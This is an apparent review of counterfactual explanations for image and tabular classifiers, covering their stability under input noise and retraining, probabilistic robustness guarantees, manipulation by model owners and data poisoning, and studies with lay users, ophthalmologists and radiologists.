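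To test *input changes*, researchers alter the original input x₁ slightly to get x₂, generate a counterfactual for each, and compare the two counterfactuals, x₁′ and x₂′. Local instability is their expected distance:

E over x₂ near x₁ of [ d(x₁′, x₂′) ]

The local Lipschitz estimate instead takes the worst case found, relative to the size of the input change:

L(x₁) = max over x₂ within ε of x₁ of ‖x₁′ − x₂′‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

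### Why a stability score can mislead

*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* derives the exact local instability of counterfactuals for a linear classifier. If the noise has variance 1 in each of n input dimensions, the expected squared distance between the nearest counterfactuals of the original and noisy inputs is n − 1, or 150,527 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The paper calls this growth with n a "curse of dimensionality".

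The number is little cause for alarm, because most of it comes from the noise in the inputs. The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so the search cancels the noise in the one direction that crosses the boundary and copies it in the other n − 1. The noise has an expected squared length of n, so the counterfactuals are slightly closer together than the inputs. The visible change, x′ − x, varies by an expected squared length of only 1. For images, it is therefore better to compare the changes than the finished pictures, or at least to divide the distance between the pictures by the distance between the inputs, as the Lipschitz estimate does.

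The same paper compared nearest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which had to lie where target-class data are common. On tabular wine data, requiring plausibility reduced the median distance between counterfactuals by 74% to 83%, depending on the classifier. On small images of handwritten digits, which the models first compressed to 40 numbers, the reduction was only 9% to 14%.

A useless method can also get a perfect stability score. Suppose a method returns the same photograph of a broadly smiling stranger for every image classified as "not smiling". Its local instability and Lipschitz estimate are both zero. The photograph is realistic, the classifier labels it "smiling", and retrained versions will very probably do so too. But the viewer learns nothing about the decision, and of the usual scores, only proximity would reveal the problem.

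### Three generators on MNIST

Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025), in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, tested image methods under both noise and retraining. They used MNIST digits, with 8 always as the target class. In the binary task, the classifier distinguished only 1 from 8, and the methods turned 1s into 8s. In the multiclass task, the methods started from 0, 3, 4, 5 and 9, the five digits most similar to 8 in their features. The classifier, a small network, was 99.95% accurate in the binary task and 98.16% accurate in the multiclass task.

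REVISE searches the latent space of a generative model separately for each image. CounteRGAN trains a GAN to produce a change that is added to the original image. C3LT trains an extra network that moves a generative model's latent codes from the original class to the target class.

Sahatova and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the original digits at five levels, from 0.001 to 0.01, all too faint to change the digits' appearance much. They generated new counterfactuals from the noisy digits. REVISE consistently produced an 8 at every noise level. C3LT always did so in the multiclass task, but only 67% of the time in the binary task. CounteRGAN's success rate fell from 43% at the lowest noise level to 36% at the highest in the multiclass task, and from 15% to 9% in the binary task.

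REVISE was the most reliable of the three methods at obtaining the target class, but the least stable. Its Lipschitz estimates were the highest, and its counterfactuals for a digit and a noisy copy often looked different. Sahatova and colleagues suggest that the search can take another path from the noisy copy and end at a different but equally valid 8.

The retraining test used ten more classifiers trained from different random seeds. The table gives the results as percentages. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many of the initially valid counterfactuals failed after retraining.

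| Task | Method | Valid at first | Invalidation rate | Valid after retraining | Share of valid ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | REVISE | 100 | 19.5 | 80.5 | 19.5 |
| | CounteRGAN | 15 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 10 |
| | C3LT | 65 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 0.8 |
| Multiclass | REVISE | 100 | 4.6 | 95.4 | 4.6 |
| | CounteRGAN | 47 | 9.3 | 37 | 20 |
| | C3LT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An invalidation rate is meaningful only alongside the initial flip rate. In the binary task, the invalidation rate is 1.5% for CounteRGAN and 19.5% for REVISE, but CounteRGAN rarely turned a one into an eight in the first place. Out of 1,000 ones, it would turn 150 into eights and lose 15 of those after retraining, which leaves 135. REVISE would turn all 1,000 into eights and lose 195, which leaves 805. CounteRGAN's rate is low because it is the 15 failures divided by all 1,000 attempts. A method that returned every digit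 unedited would score close to zero, since almost all the classifiers would agree that a 1 is a 1.

C3LT's perfect multiclass result needs a similar check. A network that generated nearly the same clear 8 for every input could also achieve it, and the retraining scores do not measure distance from the original digit.

Sahatova and colleagues were surprised that the binary task, with its simpler boundary, was more fragile. This was true of REVISE and C3LT, but CounteRGAN lost a larger share in the multiclass task. REVISE may have been more fragile in the binary task because a network can tell 1 from 8 in many ways, so networks trained from different seeds may rely on different parts of the digit.

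### Larger images and the generator's randomness

Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, include stability among five criteria for image explanations. Their method trains a generator together with a network that keeps concepts apart, and produces several series of images, each gradually strengthening one concept that affects the classifier. They report that these series are stable across similar inputs. They tested the method on celebrity portraits, computer-generated shapes and synthetic skin lesions. The lesion images measure 64 by 64 pixels and have about 16 times as many values as an MNIST digit and a twelfth as many as a 224 by 224 photograph.

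Sahatova and colleagues changed the classifier's random seed, but the generator also introduces randomness. Its training starts from random weights, and a diffusion method such as DiME draws new noise for every image. Researchers can test this variation with the measures used for input changes. They would keep the photograph and the classifier fixed, generate counterfactuals with several noise seeds and several separately trained generators, and measure the distances between the results. Any differences would then come from the explanation method.

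### A new seed or one missing record

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, tested whether counterfactuals fail after small changes in training. All six datasets are tabular and cover credit, seizures, fetal heart monitoring and drug doses. For each, they trained a base network and generated counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 networks from new random seeds, and another 100 from the original starting weights but with one training record removed.

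On the German credit data, removing a single record invalidated 36% of the counterfactuals found by minimising Euclidean distance, and changing the random seed invalidated 56%. The highest invalidation rate was 94%, on the seizure data.

Moving the counterfactual further from the original input, well past the decision boundary, is a remedy that works for a linear model, which has only one flat boundary. A deep network can have many boundaries, and moving away from one may bring the counterfactual close to another. Suppose a model with one feature accepts only values between 1 and 1.5, and an applicant has the value 0. Moving the counterfactual from 1.01 to 1.25 takes it from the edge of the accepted range to the middle, but moving it further, to 1.49, leaves it only 0.01 from the other boundary. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a network with one hidden layer.

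Distance to the nearest boundary does not reliably predict whether a counterfactual stays valid after the network is retrained, because some parts of the boundary move more than others. In experiments on six datasets, the distance between a counterfactual and its original input explained at most 17% of the variation in invalidation rates, and at most 6% on five of the datasets.

Black and colleagues instead look for counterfactuals where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. They support this with a theorem that bounds how much the average gradient around a point can change when only the last layer is retrained. The bound is tighter where the network is smooth, but it does not directly limit the invalidation rate.

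Their method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from an existing counterfactual x′ and looks within a distance δ for the point x″ that solves

max over x″ of ∫₀¹ p(y′ | t · x″) dt

As t rises from 0 to 1, the input t · x″ moves in a straight line from all zeros to x″. The integral is large if the target-class probability rises early on this line and stays high. The original aim was to penalise the steepest slope on the line directly, but that would have required second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. For a photograph, t · x″ is a darkened copy, so the method would favour images that keep their target class when dimmed. The tabular experiments do not test whether this makes an image robust to retraining.

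The table shows some of the results, with invalidation rates in percent and Euclidean distances. PGD is an adversarial attack that allows gradually larger changes to an image until the predicted class changes.

| Method | Credit: record removed | Credit: new seed | Credit: distance | Seizure: record removed | Seizure: new seed | Seizure: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Euclidean change | 36 | 56 | 4.49 | 64 | 77 | 8.23 |
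| With Stable Neighbor Search | 0 | 6 | 6.23 | 2 | 13 | 9.60 |
| PGD | 28 | 61 | 1.02 | 94 | 94 | 1.36 |
| With Stable Neighbor Search | 0 | 12 | 3.03 | 4 | 16 | 3.60 |
| Search in an autoencoder's latent space | 20 | 35 | 7.15 | 16 | 11 | 13.66 |

On the credit data, the latent search moved applicants more than twice as far as PGD with Stable Neighbor Search, but retraining with a new seed invalidated nearly three times as many of the latent search's counterfactuals. Stable Neighbor Search always increased the distance from the original. On data about home equity loans, it raised the average distance from 0.11 to 1.71 when used with a search for the smallest Euclidean change.

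A robust counterfactual is not necessarily more faithful. If every retrained network relies on the same watermark, a counterfactual that alters the watermark is both robust and faithful. But if a quirk of the current network determined the decision, a faithful counterfactual shows that quirk and will probably fail after retraining. Changing the counterfactual to make it more robust would hide the reason for the decision. An applicant who needs time to act on a counterfactual should get a robust one, but an auditor investigating the original decision may need the one that shows the quirk.

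### What a probabilistic guarantee assumes

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, go further and prove a lower limit on the chance that a counterfactual survives. Let m be the original model's target-class probability and M the new model's. The method draws k random points xᵢ around the counterfactual, with variance σ² in each input, and computes a score:

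R(x′) = (1/k) Σᵢ ( m(xᵢ) − γ · ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ )

The score is high if the original model is confident throughout the neighbourhood. The number γ limits how steeply any new model's output can change, and γₘ does the same for the original. The theorem states that

P( M(x′) ≥ R(x′) − ε ) ≥ 1 − exp( −k · ε² / (8 · (γₘ + γ)² · σ²) )

If R(x′) − ε is at least 0.5, the counterfactual therefore very probably keeps its target class. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

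- Averaged over all possible retrainings, the new model's output at any point equals the original's.
- No new model's output changes more steeply than γ allows.
- On the data manifold, outputs vary little between retrained models.
- For every new model, the average output around the counterfactual stays within ε′ of the original's, where ε′ is less than half of ε.

The theorem depends heavily on its last assumption, which requires the new model to behave much like the original near the counterfactual. That is already close to what the theorem is meant to prove.

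The guarantee is also hard to use for large images. Hamman and colleagues chose σ = 0.1 for tabular features between 0 and 1. In a 224 by 224 colour image, noise of that size moves a point a distance of about 39. The linear portrait classifier's probability can change by up to 0.97 per unit of distance, so R would be about −37. The theorem's lower bound on the probability would then be negative, which makes it uninformative. A much smaller σ avoids this, but then the last assumption applies almost directly to the counterfactual.

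Since γ is usually unknown, Hamman and colleagues replace γ · ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ with |m(x′) − m(xᵢ)|. This version has no guarantee, but it worked well on tabular data. On the home equity data, only 13.5% of the counterfactuals with the smallest Euclidean change remained valid across 50 networks trained with new seeds. After the method moved them to points with a higher score, 98.5% remained valid, but their average distance from the original rose from 0.11 to 0.29.

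*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) introduces BetaRCE, which uses experiments to obtain a probabilistic guarantee that a counterfactual will keep its class when the model changes. The user specifies which changes to allow, such as new seeds or different layer sizes. BetaRCE trains k models with changes chosen at random from this set and counts how many give the counterfactual the same class. From this count, it estimates δ, the probability that the class stays the same across all allowed models, and uses a Beta distribution to express the uncertainty. It then moves the counterfactual as little as possible until δ is high enough.

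The number of models limits the survival probability that the method can guarantee. The method starts from a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5 and adds 1 to the first parameter for each model that agrees. If all 32 models in the method's experiments agree, the survival probability is at least 94% with 95% confidence. With ten models, the number in the MNIST study, the method can guarantee at most 83%, and a guarantee of 99% would require about 190 models.

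On the home equity data, the unadjusted counterfactuals remained valid 75% of the time after the model was retrained with a new random seed. BetaRCE raised this to 90%, the guaranteed level. When the researchers resampled the training data instead, BetaRCE raised the rate from 79% to 88%, slightly below the guarantee. The guarantee does not formally cover changes outside the declared set, and robustness fell by up to 4 percentage points in some tests of such changes.

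BetaRCE's test needs only the models' decisions, so a hospital could apply it to a finished counterfactual image if it had the resources to train dozens of networks. The method's search is less suitable for images because it samples random points around the counterfactual, which would add noise to a photograph.

Neither guarantee covers deliberate changes to the model. Hamman and colleagues prove that, for any counterfactual, someone can build a model that behaves like the original almost everywhere but does not assign that counterfactual to its target class.

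### Models trained to mislead

A model's owner can also train it so that its counterfactuals mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, using tabular data on credit and on crime in US communities. Recourse under their models appeared equally easy for two groups, but after a small, specific change to one group's records, the same search found much easier recourse for that group. In their illustration, changing a man's age by half a year was enough.

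The manipulation exploits the fact that a gradient-based search stops at a local minimum, a point where no small step improves the result, even if a much closer counterfactual exists elsewhere. The researchers trained the model so that searches from ordinary records ended at distant counterfactuals, while searches from the slightly changed records ended at nearby ones.

On the crime data, the method of Wachter and colleagues found average distances of 35.7 for one group and 35.3 for the other. With the small change, the second group's average fell to 1.8, a factor of about 20. For three other search methods on the same data, the distance fell by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. On the credit data, it fell by a factor of about 2 for all four methods. The manipulated models were almost as accurate as ordinary ones, and on the crime data their counterfactuals did not look unusually unrealistic.

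The search itself fails here, whereas the impossibility theorem concerns jumps that even a perfect search cannot avoid. The model's decision about a point does not depend on where the search started, so the closer counterfactual is also valid for the unchanged record. The reported distance of 35.3 was therefore not the shortest available.

As shown earlier, the distance to the true nearest counterfactual differs little between nearly identical records, so if two such records receive very different distances, the search has missed a closer counterfactual for at least one of them. An auditor can repeat each search from many slightly altered starting points and keep the nearest valid result before comparing the groups.

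Adding noise to the starting point was also the most effective defence that Slack and colleagues tested. When they trained new manipulated models against a search with this noise, the advantage on the crime data shrank from a factor of 20 to 1.2. These models were also less accurate, at 75% instead of about 81%. Letting the search change fewer features also weakened the manipulation. So did using a smaller model, but this reduced accuracy from 80% to 72%.

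The attack assumes that the model's owner knows which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues leave open whether it would work against a different method, so an auditor has good reason to use several and not announce all of them in advance. A method that provably finds the nearest counterfactual would be even safer, but the exact methods in the survey by Jiang and colleagues require a lot of computation.

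Auditors should also ask where the training data came from. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can make recourse harder for one person, a group or everyone just by adding records to the training data. Repeating the search would not reveal the attack, because the nearest counterfactual really is further away.

The manipulation results all come from tabular data, but image classifiers may be more vulnerable. The attack by Slack and colleagues worked better on the crime data, with 99 features, than on the credit data, with 7. They attribute this to the larger number of features, and an image has many thousands. Restricting the search to a few pixels would make little sense. To reduce the number of variables, an auditor can instead search a short latent code and compare the results with those of a pixel search.

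## Studies with lay participants and clinicians

A counterfactual can be faithful to the classifier and remain valid after retraining, yet still lead a viewer to the wrong conclusion about the classifier. Only studies with people can show how often this happens, and few papers include one. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations, in which only 36 tested explanations with users and only 7% compared different methods with users.

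These studies measure four outcomes. *Realism* is whether people can tell a counterfactual from a real photograph. *Liking* is whether they find an explanation clear, satisfying or convincing. *Understanding* is whether they can correctly say what the model responds to, or predict what it will do. *Better decisions* is whether they act more successfully with the explanation than without it.

Papers that introduce image methods often measure only how realistic the images look and how much people like them. Boreiko and colleagues asked participants whether each counterfactual was realistic, meaningful and subtle. The best-rated images included a promontory turned into a volcano and a hummingbird turned into a brambling, and the worst-rated included a paddle turned into a bearskin hat. People can answer all three questions without thinking about the classifier. Augustin and colleagues showed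 volunteers an original photograph with counterfactuals from three methods in random order. The volunteers were researchers in machine learning and related fields, who know far more about classifiers than most people who might receive an explanation.

### Two invented animals with known biases

To test understanding, researchers need to know the right answer. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) therefore used Two4Two, the set of computer-generated animals mentioned earlier. Each image shows one of two animals made of eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs closer to the middle of its body than a "Stretchy" does. The researchers can separately set the leg position, animal colour, block shape, posture and background colour.

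They planted two biases, one in colour and one in block shape. When the legs were in an intermediate position that did not reveal the class, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour gave the classifier extra information. When the legs did reveal the class, Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, so shape added no information. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

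The classifier was 96.7% accurate. It was itself an invertible network, with features z = φ(x) and score w·z + b, so the counterfactual is

x′ = φ⁻¹(z + α · w)

and the score changes by exactly α · ‖w‖². No separate generative model is involved, so nothing in the picture comes from one.

The study compared three kinds of explanation, each with the same number of images. One group saw rows of counterfactuals in which an animal gradually changed from one class to the other. Another saw a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted by the model's score into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The third group saw "concepts", which are sets of images whose highlighted regions produced similar activity inside the network.

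Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people online, all with an academic degree, and randomly assigned 80 to each group. Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system, gave a written reason, and earned £0.40 for each correct answer. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and main tests. They excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192.

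The table shows how much each attribute affected the classifier and what percentage of participants judged that attribute correctly. R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's score that a linear relationship with the attribute explains.

| Attribute | Decisions flipped by changing it (%) | R² | Correct with grid (%) | Correct with counterfactuals (%) | Correct with concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
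| Position of legs | 41.7 | 0.93 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal's colour | 7.1 | 0.75 | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape of blocks | 3.9 | 0.31 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | 2.6 | 0.01 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 3.5–3.6 | 0.00 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, participants did not do significantly better with counterfactuals than with the grid (P = 0.44). On average, they judged 4.2 of the five attributes correctly with counterfactuals and 4.0 with the grid. Even this small difference may be overstated, because the researchers excluded 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals and 9 of the 80 who saw the grid. If counterfactuals confused more people, removing the confused ones would have raised that group's average. With concepts, participants did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

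The similar averages combine opposite effects. Counterfactuals helped people notice the colour bias but led some to believe that the background mattered. Both differences were significant after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.033 for each), though the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

The written answers show why some participants were wrong about the background. Of the people who saw counterfactuals, 29 noticed no change in the background and called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant, which accounts for nearly all the wrong answers. The other nine thought the change was too slight to matter. Sixt and colleagues measured the changes by training a second network to estimate each attribute from an image. Along a row of counterfactuals, the legs changed by 0.66 on average, the animal's colour by 0.44 and the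 background by only 0.045.

The background did change a little along the direction that the classifier uses, so these participants had seen something real, but they had no way to judge its importance. The line between relevant and irrelevant attributes is also less clear than the scoring suggests. Changing the background flipped 2.6% of decisions, not much less than the 3.9% for shape, which counted as relevant. However, changes in shape moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while changes in the background could raise or lower it. Telling participants how much each attribute affects the score might have prevented the error, but the study did not test this.

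Some participants in every group assumed that an attribute mattered only if it fit every image. One person who saw the grid wrote that there were both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies, so colour could not matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others thought colour made one class more likely, and they handled exceptions better. A person who sees only one counterfactual cannot learn that a feature usually, but not always, affects the decision.

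Participants often missed biases even with the grid. In a preliminary study by Sixt and colleagues, 49% of 43 participants found the colour bias with it. In an earlier experiment with 30 people, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021, *Two4Two*) used a larger grid and a different set of biases; 43% found the colour bias and 47% found a bias in how the animals were rotated. A better explanation could help more people find such biases, but a new method should first have to beat the grid, which only requires sorting ordinary images by the model's scores.

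### Earlier experiments with images

The older evidence is weaker. Delaney and colleagues review three experiments on counterfactual explanations of images that they consider at least indicative. In one, by Goyal and colleagues, 26 people learned to tell similar bird species apart. Those who saw the regions that distinguished one species from another were right 77.8% of the time, against 71.1% for those who saw no explanation. With so few people, the difference was not significant at the usual level. The task also tested whether people had learned about birds rather than about a classifier.

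Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people sketch everyday objects for a program to recognise. When the program got a sketch wrong, showing people similar sketches of the intended object made them feel they understood the program better. Showing similar sketches from other classes, which is closer to a counterfactual, did not. Akula and colleagues reported large benefits for their own counterfactual method, but they divided 20 experts among ten conditions, so the result for experts comes from two people who each saw five test images.

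### How people correct a misclassified image

Delaney and colleagues also asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. For a 5 that the network had labelled 3, for example, the student had to draw or erase pixels so that the network would label it 5. Half the students could edit freely, and the other half had to make the smallest possible changes. A pilot with five more students used 30 misclassified sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

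The researchers averaged the students' edits of each image and compared the result with counterfactuals from four methods. Three of these, including the 2017 search, changed the digits far less than people did. Students who had to make minimal changes altered the digits less than the other students, but still more than these three methods did. REVISE, which searches a generative model's latent space, made changes closest in size to people's.

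People also made clearer examples of the intended class than the methods did. The network gave the students' digits an average probability of 0.94 for that class, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for the three methods with small changes and 0.33 for REVISE. These averages come from repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, which tests how certain its predictions are. People had a smaller lead on other measures of realism, and REVISE scored best on one. When the network misclassified a sketch of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the methods that returned an image changed only a few scattered pixels.

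Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to a typical member of the target class. However, they observed what students drew and did not ask which explanation the students preferred or test whether they learned anything from either kind. The students knew the correct label and what a 5 should look like, but nothing about how the network decides, so their drawings represent human knowledge of digits. Averaging many drawings may also have made the human images look more typical than a single student's drawing.

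The result still suggests that people given a minimally altered image may not recognise it as an answer to the question they asked. But replacing it with a well-formed 5 would hide how small a change was enough to alter the network's decision. Designers of explanations could avoid this choice by showing both images, each clearly labelled.

### When people and classifiers change their minds

Spanos and colleagues compared people with classifiers on street scenes labelled "stop" or "move". Their method, V-CECE, adds, removes or replaces one object at a time until the classifier changes its label. Volunteers viewed the same sequence of pictures, marked the step at which they thought the label should change, and judged whether the last picture had visible errors. The table gives some of the averages.

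| Classifier | Edits until the classifier changed its label | Edits until people would have changed it | Final pictures without visible errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7 |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2 |
| Swin transformer | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning first | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0 |

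In one scene, a car blocks the road. When the first edit removed the car, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both changed their answer to "move". DenseNet changed its answer only after six edits, which had also removed the pavement and a building and added a strange halo. Spanos and colleagues infer that the vision-language models understand the scene much as people do, while the ordinary networks rely on something else.

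DenseNet needed five more edits to change its label after the car had gone, which makes it doubtful that the car alone caused the "stop" label. The comparison between the two types of model is less reliable. Each sequence ended when the classifier changed its label, so people could not choose a later step than the classifier did. If a classifier switched early, for whatever reason, people had little room to disagree with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose where new objects should go, which may have produced pictures that suit models of the same family.

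Spanos and colleagues describe their group of volunteers as modest in size and did not measure how often the volunteers agreed with one another. The paper's table gives 59.7% as the share of correct DenseNet pictures, but its text gives the same figure as the share of incorrect ones. The volunteers said what the label should be and were not asked what the classifier would do, so the study measured agreement between people and models, not whether the pictures helped anyone understand a model.

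### Standard scores and users' ratings

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard scores predict how people respond to counterfactuals. If they did, researchers could often skip user studies. The study used tabular data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, so the results apply only indirectly to images. The 167 participants each saw 12 of 85 counterfactuals, in tables with the changed values highlighted. They rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

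The researchers compared the average of these ratings with seven computed scores, including the number of features changed, the distance from the original, and a second classifier's agreement with the target class. Across all the data, only the trust score correlated significantly with the ratings, at 0.31. This score measures how much closer the counterfactual lies to training examples of its predicted class than to those of other classes. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

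The relationship also varied by dataset. On the mushroom data, several scores for the number and size of changes had moderate to strong negative correlations with the ratings. On the obesity data, most correlations were positive, and on the heart data, none was significant. The paper concludes that people wanted fewer changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. This assumes that higher ratings are better, but participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". The paper does not mention reversing the scale, so the contrast between the datasets is more reliable than the direction of either preference.

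Combining scores hardly helped predict ratings. Linear models and most nonlinear models predicted the ratings of new explanations worse than guessing the average did. The best reported model for satisfaction on the heart data used three scores and explained 33% of the variation, and adding more scores made the predictions worse.

The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, so it could reliably detect only strong relationships within each dataset. Individual raters also agreed little with each other, which limits how well any score could predict their opinions. The study is good evidence against using these scores in place of asking people, at least for tabular data. The usual scores for images, such as FID and LPIPS, would need to be tested separately.

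The scores can still be useful despite their low agreement with the ratings, because all five questions were about how good the explanation seemed and none tested what the participant had learned. For example, a faithful counterfactual that reveals that the classifier relies on a watermark might get poor ratings for plausibility but be the most valuable explanation in the set.

### Single points and intervals

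*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do with an explanation, again with tabular data. A model predicted Dutch house prices from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. The researchers randomly assigned 236 people to four groups. The first saw no explanation, and the second saw how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The third saw a point counterfactual, a single set of feature values that would lower the prediction by €50,000. The fourth saw an interval counterfactual, which gives ranges of feature values instead of exact ones.

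In the first part, participants saw 20 houses with the model's prediction and an explanation, and estimated each house's true price. Only the interval group was significantly more accurate than the group without explanations, with an estimated improvement of 0.164 in standardised units (p < 0.05). The estimated improvement for the point group was 0.123 (p = 0.079). The paper says its results "firmly establish" the superiority of intervals, but it reports no significant differences between the types of explanation, so the results do not show that intervals are better than points.

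In the second part, participants saw 20 new houses without explanations and had to guess what the model would predict. This is a more direct test of whether they understood the model, and no group did significantly better than another. In the first part, participants may have used the explanations to adjust a particular price without learning how the model worked.

In the third part, participants chose whether to price each of 30 houses themselves or let the model do it. When all ten features were visible, the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three features. Röber and colleagues treat these choices as a sign of trust. Relying on the model was usually sensible here, because participants tended to make larger errors on their own. The study did not vary the model's accuracy, so it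 cannot show whether intervals would also make people rely on a bad model.

Intervals are easy to present for numerical features such as living area or income, but for an image, a range would have to be shown as several pictures or an animation. No study described here has compared either format with a single altered image.

### Retinal images that pass as real

Medical studies also include viewers who know what a disease should look like. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023) uses counterfactuals of retinal photographs to explain a classifier that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its main method is a version of DVCE, which combines a diffusion model with gradients from both an ordinary classifier and an adversarially robust one.

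Six ophthalmologists and four AI specialists who work with eye images each completed 80 trials. In each trial, they saw two real photographs and one counterfactual, all of the same class, for up to 20 seconds and tried to pick out the artificial image. They identified diffusion counterfactuals in 36.3% of trials, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. With an older method that searches in pixel space, ophthalmologists found the artificial image 90.4% of the time and AI specialists 80.6%. Diffusion counterfactuals that removed disease were easier to spot than those that added it, possibly because the diffusion model smoothed the areas where lesions had been.

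This is strong evidence that the images look realistic, but it has limits. The participants included some of the paper's authors, and the images were only 224 by 224 pixels, which may have hidden small flaws. The researchers did not ask the ophthalmologists what the classifier responded to or whether the images would change a diagnosis. An image can also look real without changing the classifier's decision. At the setting the researchers chose, 14% of attempts to turn a diseased retina into a healthy one did not change the classifier's label.

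The robust classifier was necessary for this quality. The diffusion model added hardly noticeable lesions when only the ordinary classifier guided it. But robustness reduces accuracy, as the table shows. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. OCT scans show a cross-section of the retina.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy or not | Accuracy (%) | 92.4 | 90.0 |
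| | Balanced accuracy (%) | 80.7 | 74.4 |
| Five grades of retinopathy | Accuracy (%) | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| | Agreement with the correct grade (kappa, at most 1) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Four classes of OCT scan | Accuracy (%) | 96.4 | 95.0 |
| | Balanced accuracy (%) | 95.9 | 93.3 |

The fall in balanced accuracy, from 80.7% to 74.4%, is a better guide to what patients would lose than the 2.4-percentage-point fall in accuracy in the first row. About 90% of the test photographs counted as normal, so a program that called every retina normal would be about as accurate as the robust classifier.

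Ilanchezian and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping the ordinary classifier for diagnosis and using the robust one only to help generate the images. This makes the explanations less reliable, because the clear lesions, like the details in DVCE's ImageNet pictures, are probably due largely to the robust classifier. An ophthalmologist who sees a sharp, realistic haemorrhage may conclude that the diagnostic classifier relies on haemorrhages, but the experiment provides no evidence that it does.

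### Radiologists and chest X-rays

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) comes closer to measuring a clinical judgement. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, looked at 240 X-rays for which a classifier had predicted one of six conditions. Half of the predictions were wrong. For each X-ray, the radiologists rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5, once with a counterfactual and once with three standard saliency maps. The counterfactual was a short looping video in which the features behind the prediction gradually faded, shown with a heat map of the changes.

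Ideally, an explanation would raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. Compared with the standard maps, the counterfactuals raised confidence in correct predictions by an average of 0.15 points (p = 0.01), equivalent to a one-point increase in about one reading out of seven and no change in the rest. Confidence in wrong predictions also rose, by 0.04 points, but this increase was not significant (p = 0.57).

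On average, the counterfactuals did not help radiologists catch false positives, which was the study's aim. The gap in confidence between correct and wrong predictions widened by only 0.11 points. If the readings were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.09, so chance could easily explain it. With only two radiologists, the results are also weak evidence of how others would respond. Some of the effect may have come from the animation, since the counterfactuals moved and the standard maps did not.

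The results were better for two of the conditions. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 points when the prediction was correct and fell by 0.15 when it was wrong. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. In some X-rays, the classifier had mistaken a port, a small device implanted under the skin, for a mass. The counterfactual video showed the port shrinking. The radiologists knew enough to recognize the error from this change, which gave them a specific reason to reject the prediction.

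One radiologist also suspected that the classifier recognised a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, by the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. This would be a serious shortcut, because the classifier might miss patients who had not yet been treated. Researchers could test this by removing only the tube from the X-rays and checking whether the prediction changes. The study does not report such a test, so the suspicion is plausible but unconfirmed.

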